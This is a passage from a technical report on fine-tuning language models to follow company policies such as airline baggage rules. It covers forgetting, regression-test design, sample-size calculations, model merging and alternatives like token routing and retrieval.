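| The router chooses wrongly | Wrong rules | Wrong rules |

For Qwen3-32B, this would solve the replacement problem without any new training method. Whenever the router loaded no adapter, the model would follow a policy in its prompt as well as it did originally. Forgetting could still occur while an adapter was active. A model that became worse at arithmetic during policy training would still be worse at it in every conversation under that policy. The override tests would probably remain difficult too.

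Storing the adapters takes a modest amount of space. If an adapter had 1.6% as many weights as a 32-billion-weight model, the ratio in the earlier single-matrix example, it would take up about 1 gigabyte at two bytes per weight. Adapters for a hundred policies would take up about 100 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the model itself.

Africa and Holmes tested two ideas related to loading one adapter per policy, which none of these experiments did. In the first, a frozen adapter supplied the unwanted trait during training while another adapter learned from the data, and they then removed the frozen one. This made the unwanted trait harder to bring back in two of three models but erased the wanted trait. The second, called GRAFT, sends the updates from flagged examples into separate weights and deletes those weights at the end. It leaked less than the trained token in 11 of 12 comparisons, but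 it also deleted useful learning. A Gemma model trained with GRAFT gave historical background in 13% of its sports answers, compared with 89% for the trained token.

Removable weights therefore separate behaviours well, but removing them also removes anything useful the model learned in them. This matters little if each policy is independent of the others. An airline whose policies share most of their rules might train the shared rules into the model itself and keep only the differences in adapters. The shared rules would still need a contrasting data set.

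## Testing for regressions before release

None of these safeguards works on every model, so a company has to compare the old and new versions before customers use the new one. Suppose an airline starts giving regular members in economy two free bags instead of one. It retrains its agent and tests both versions on 1,000 booking requests, 50 of which depend on the changed allowance. Judged by the new rules, the old version gets those 50 wrong, along with 50 others. The new version gets the 50 changed requests right but still fails the other 50, as well as 50 that the old version handled, so both versions score 90%.

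The airline can see the damage by excluding the requests whose correct answer has changed. Of the other 950, the old version got 900 right (94.7%) and the new one 850 (89.5%). Gains can still offset losses within this group, so the airline also needs a list of the requests that went from right to wrong.

### Counting lost items

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts losses item by item on 12 public benchmarks. With multiple-choice questions, a lost item may only be a lucky guess that did not recur, so the paper subtracts an estimate of these. If F is the share of items that went from right to wrong, a and b are the accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options, then

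adjusted forgetting = max(F − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1), 0)

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but gets 50 questions wrong that it had previously got right. Guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the 200 wrong answers before training suggest that about 67 of the right answers were lucky. The formula assumes that 20% of these, the overall error rate, turn wrong afterwards. Luck therefore explains about 13 of the 50 lost items, and the other 37 count as real losses. For the paper's example, a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, the formula gives 8%, not the 6% stated in the paper.

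The correction is probably too small. If the model still doesn't know the answers to those 67 questions, it will guess wrong on three-quarters of them (about 50) rather than a fifth, so guessing alone could explain every lost item in the example.

Random sampling causes similar changes in open-ended tasks. Even without training, a model with a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks would, on a second run, fail about 90 tasks it had passed and pass about 90 it had failed. The airline can measure both effects by running the old version twice and counting how many items change. It should then look most closely at items that the old version gets right every time and the new version gets wrong every time.

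The paper covers nearly 30 combinations of model and training.

| Type of training | Forgetting | Gains in other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Limited |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | Mostly low, highest in culture and general knowledge | Large in maths and logic |
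| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

In most of these groups, larger models forgot slightly less. Training data seemed to matter too. OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, had low to moderate forgetting, while models trained narrowly on code reasoning had consistently high forgetting. Some of that loss came from answer format, because the code models put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. A policy document is also narrow training material, so an airline should expect results closer to those of the code models.

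### Behaviour that general scores miss

Thede and colleagues built their CapTrack test suite because knowledge scores miss many changes that users notice. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 items in total, and covers three areas:

- what a model can do, including reasoning, staying faithful to a source and working in several languages
- what it does by default, such as refusing, leaving out information or writing at length
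- how it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool calls, citations and conversations with several turns.

Each result is a percentage change from the original model. A loss of 1% to 5% counts as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and anything larger as catastrophic. Some changes, such as shorter answers, may be useful for a particular job.

The wider range matters because training can improve some abilities while harming others. After training on legal data, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. The IFEval check that Liu and colleagues ran on Qwen3-32B would have missed this loss.

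Several of the behaviours most easily damaged by fine-tuning matter to an airline. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Llama models' scores on multilingual tests fell by up to 29.4%. Llama models also became 17.5% less likely to attempt requests with missing details, and Gemma models became 54.9% less likely. Performance in multi-turn conversations fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma. Tool use declined less, by 7.2% in Llama, mostly in conversations that needed several tool calls.

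Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did much less damage than SFT. Under matched conditions, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with SFT. DPO could also repair some of the damage from SFT. For example, Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. But DPO on its own made Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests, so an airline that used it to repair a model would need to test refusals again afterwards.

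### Merging the old and new weights

If the tests find a regression, developers may try to repair the model without retraining it. Model merging averages the weights from before and after training:

θ_merged = α θ_before + (1 − α) θ_after

For a LoRA adapter on a frozen model, this means scaling the adapter's update by 1 − α, which takes almost no work to try.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, merging a model's original weights with its trained weights did not reliably help. Even a small share of the original weights made two of three models worse, one of them severely. The third improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount. The two sets of weights may have been too far apart for their average to work well. Thede and colleagues got more consistent results with a different merging method. A larger share of the original weights reduced forgetting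 but also reduced the gain on legal tasks. Lowering the rank of a LoRA adapter also reduced both.

This is a bad trade-off for a strict rule. In the earlier calculation with tags, training raised the score for "free" over "$50" from −3 to 3. Halving that change would leave the score at 0, so the agent would charge for the free bag half the time.

### A test set for one policy

Liu and colleagues' tests are a good start, but a release test also needs to cover the reasoning format, safety refusals, and prompts without the policy.

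| Test | What the prompt contains | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The policy's tag and a customer request | Correct actions, against the original model with the document in its prompt |
| Policy absent | A similar request without the tag or document | Answers that follow the trained rule, against the original model's rate |
| Replaced policy | The full document of another policy | Correct actions under that document |
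| Partial override | The tag and the text of a few changed rules | Changed and unchanged rules, scored separately |
| Questions about the policy | The tag and a question such as "How many free bags does a silver member get in economy?" | Correct answers for every branch of the rule |
| General instruction following | IFEval, plus requests in other languages, with missing details or over several turns | Items lost since the old version |
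| Reasoning format | Policy tasks and unrelated problems | Share of answers with a complete, non-empty reasoning block |
| Safety refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound similar | Harmful answers and needless refusals |

Qwen3-32B failed the replaced-policy test almost completely. The reasoning test needs a separate count because a model can stop reasoning while its accuracy on the trained task rises. In every test, developers should keep some items out of both training and the search for good settings.

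### How many items it takes

Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of items and the airline wants to detect a fall to 87%. Both versions answer the same items. Let l be the share lost, g the share gained and d = l − g the drop, here 0.03. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the approximate number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (l + g − d²) / d²

If the new version loses 5% of items and gains 2%, this gives 7.84 × (0.07 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 600.

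| Lost | Gained | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | About 250 |
| 5% | 2% | About 600 |
| 8% | 5% | About 1,125 |
| 11.7% | 8.7% | About 1,770 |

In the last row, success on an item with one version is independent of success with the other, so the airline would need just as many items per version if it tested the two versions on different items. Every row requires more than the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. A task generator such as CC-Gen can produce as many as needed.

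The 5% false-alarm rate covers changes in both directions, so an unchanged model would seem to get worse 2.5% of the time on any one test. Across eight independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. Developers can repeat a failed test on fresh items before abandoning an update.

Some failures are serious enough to need a stricter limit than three percentage points. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests, the airline can be 95% confident that the true rate on requests of that kind is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean results only 4.9% of the time. The airline should set these limits before training, along with its budget for forgetting, so that it isn't tempted to relax them if the model scores well on the new rule.

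### Giving the fine-tuned answer to the original model

A company may still be able to use an update that fails these tests. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the request, that answer without its reasoning, and an instruction to change the answer only where it finds a concrete error.

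Researchers tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models in maths, coding and nutrition. Fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points across 11 measures. Two of those measures, both from the nutrition models, fell by about 75 points each, and without them the average loss is 23.7 points. Many of the measures concern format or language, such as whether the model answered a Spanish request in Spanish, so the 33.2-point average doesn't mean that the models lost a third of their knowledge.

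| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with the fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, maths models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Answering in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The method can also combine abilities within one answer. On maths problems with formatting rules, the original models both solved the problem and followed the rules 21.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 15.1%. Always picking the better of their two answers would have reached 27.2%, but the method reached 30.7%.

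A policy agent would be a harder case because the original model can check a calculation but can't check a fee without the baggage rules. It might change a correct "free" back to $50, though a safety test suggests that it would usually leave the answer alone. Tang and colleagues gave original models answers from models whose refusals had been removed. The original models gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time on their own and 62.3% of the time with the supplied answers, close to the altered models' 71.1%. An original model that relies this much on supplied answers would probably repeat an answer based on a new baggage rule, but it would also repeat an unsafe answer or one based on a leaked rule.

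The second step added at most 13% to the tokens written in maths and coding, where the first answer included long reasoning. For meal descriptions, where the first answer was short, the second step used 1.4 to 2 times as many tokens as the first. Policy answers may be similarly short. An agent would also have to run the second step before each booking or refund, since a later correction cannot prevent the action.

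### Switching models from token to token

Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, keep the original model running and use the fine-tuned one only for certain tokens. They train a small router on tokens that the original model predicts incorrectly and the fine-tuned model predicts correctly. During generation, the router reads the original model's internal activations and estimates how much the fine-tuned model is needed.

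In two models trained on maths and medicine, SFT lowered general scores by 3.4% to 14.5%. Routing cut this loss to at most 0.5% and scored higher on the new subject than SFT alone. It used the fine-tuned model for about a third of tokens.

A baggage rule may depend on a single token, which the router could mishandle because it averages each new estimate equally with its previous running value to avoid erratic switching. If that value is 0 and the estimate jumps to 0.9 at the fee, the result is 0.45. At that level, the method mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model a 45% weight. If the fine-tuned model gives "free" a probability of 0.95 and the original gives it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.46, so the agent would charge $50 more often than not. Ki and colleagues did not test policy documents, and an airline could adjust the averaging.

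### Retrieving the rules or keeping them in the prompt

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it only the relevant rules. In the small trial by Liu and colleagues, GraphRAG led to no correct answers. They think this was partly because it organises text around the people and things mentioned there, and so can miss conditions only weakly linked to them. It also returned long passages for simple queries, which reduced the savings.

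A company could instead retrieve rules by task. The first stage of CAP-CPT already lists which tasks each rule affects, so a booking request could bring up every rule marked for booking, including the baggage allowances. A person would have to check the list, because the automatic analysis on τ-bench missed many of the simpler rules.

Keeping the whole document in the prompt is the simplest design and cannot cause forgetting, but it doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rules. With five tasks and the policy in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, completed 75% of tasks with simple rules but only 6% of those with the most deeply nested rules.

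| Design | Cost per request | Evidence on accuracy | Reversing a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules trained into the model | Lowest | Qwen3 at the hardest level: 47% with gold reasoning, 58% with its own | Reload the old weights, which contain the old rules |
| Fine-tuned answer given to the original model | Two answers | About two points below SFT in maths and coding, untested on policies | Stop using the fine-tuned model |
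| Switching from token to token | The original model throughout, plus the fine-tuned one for some tokens | Better than SFT in maths and medicine, untested on policies | Switch off the router |
| Retrieved rules | A search and a shorter prompt | No correct answers in one small trial | Edit the stored rules |
| Full document in the prompt | Highest for long documents, less with stored calculations | Qwen3 at the hardest level: 53% | Edit the document |

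In the first three designs, undoing the update leaves the airline with an agent that doesn't know the new allowance. Adding the changed rule to the old fine-tuned model's prompt is risky, since Qwen3 completed at most 25% of override tasks. The original model with the updated document in its prompt is a safer fallback. The airline already needs this setup as the baseline for the task-completion test, so it can keep the setup ready in case an update fails.
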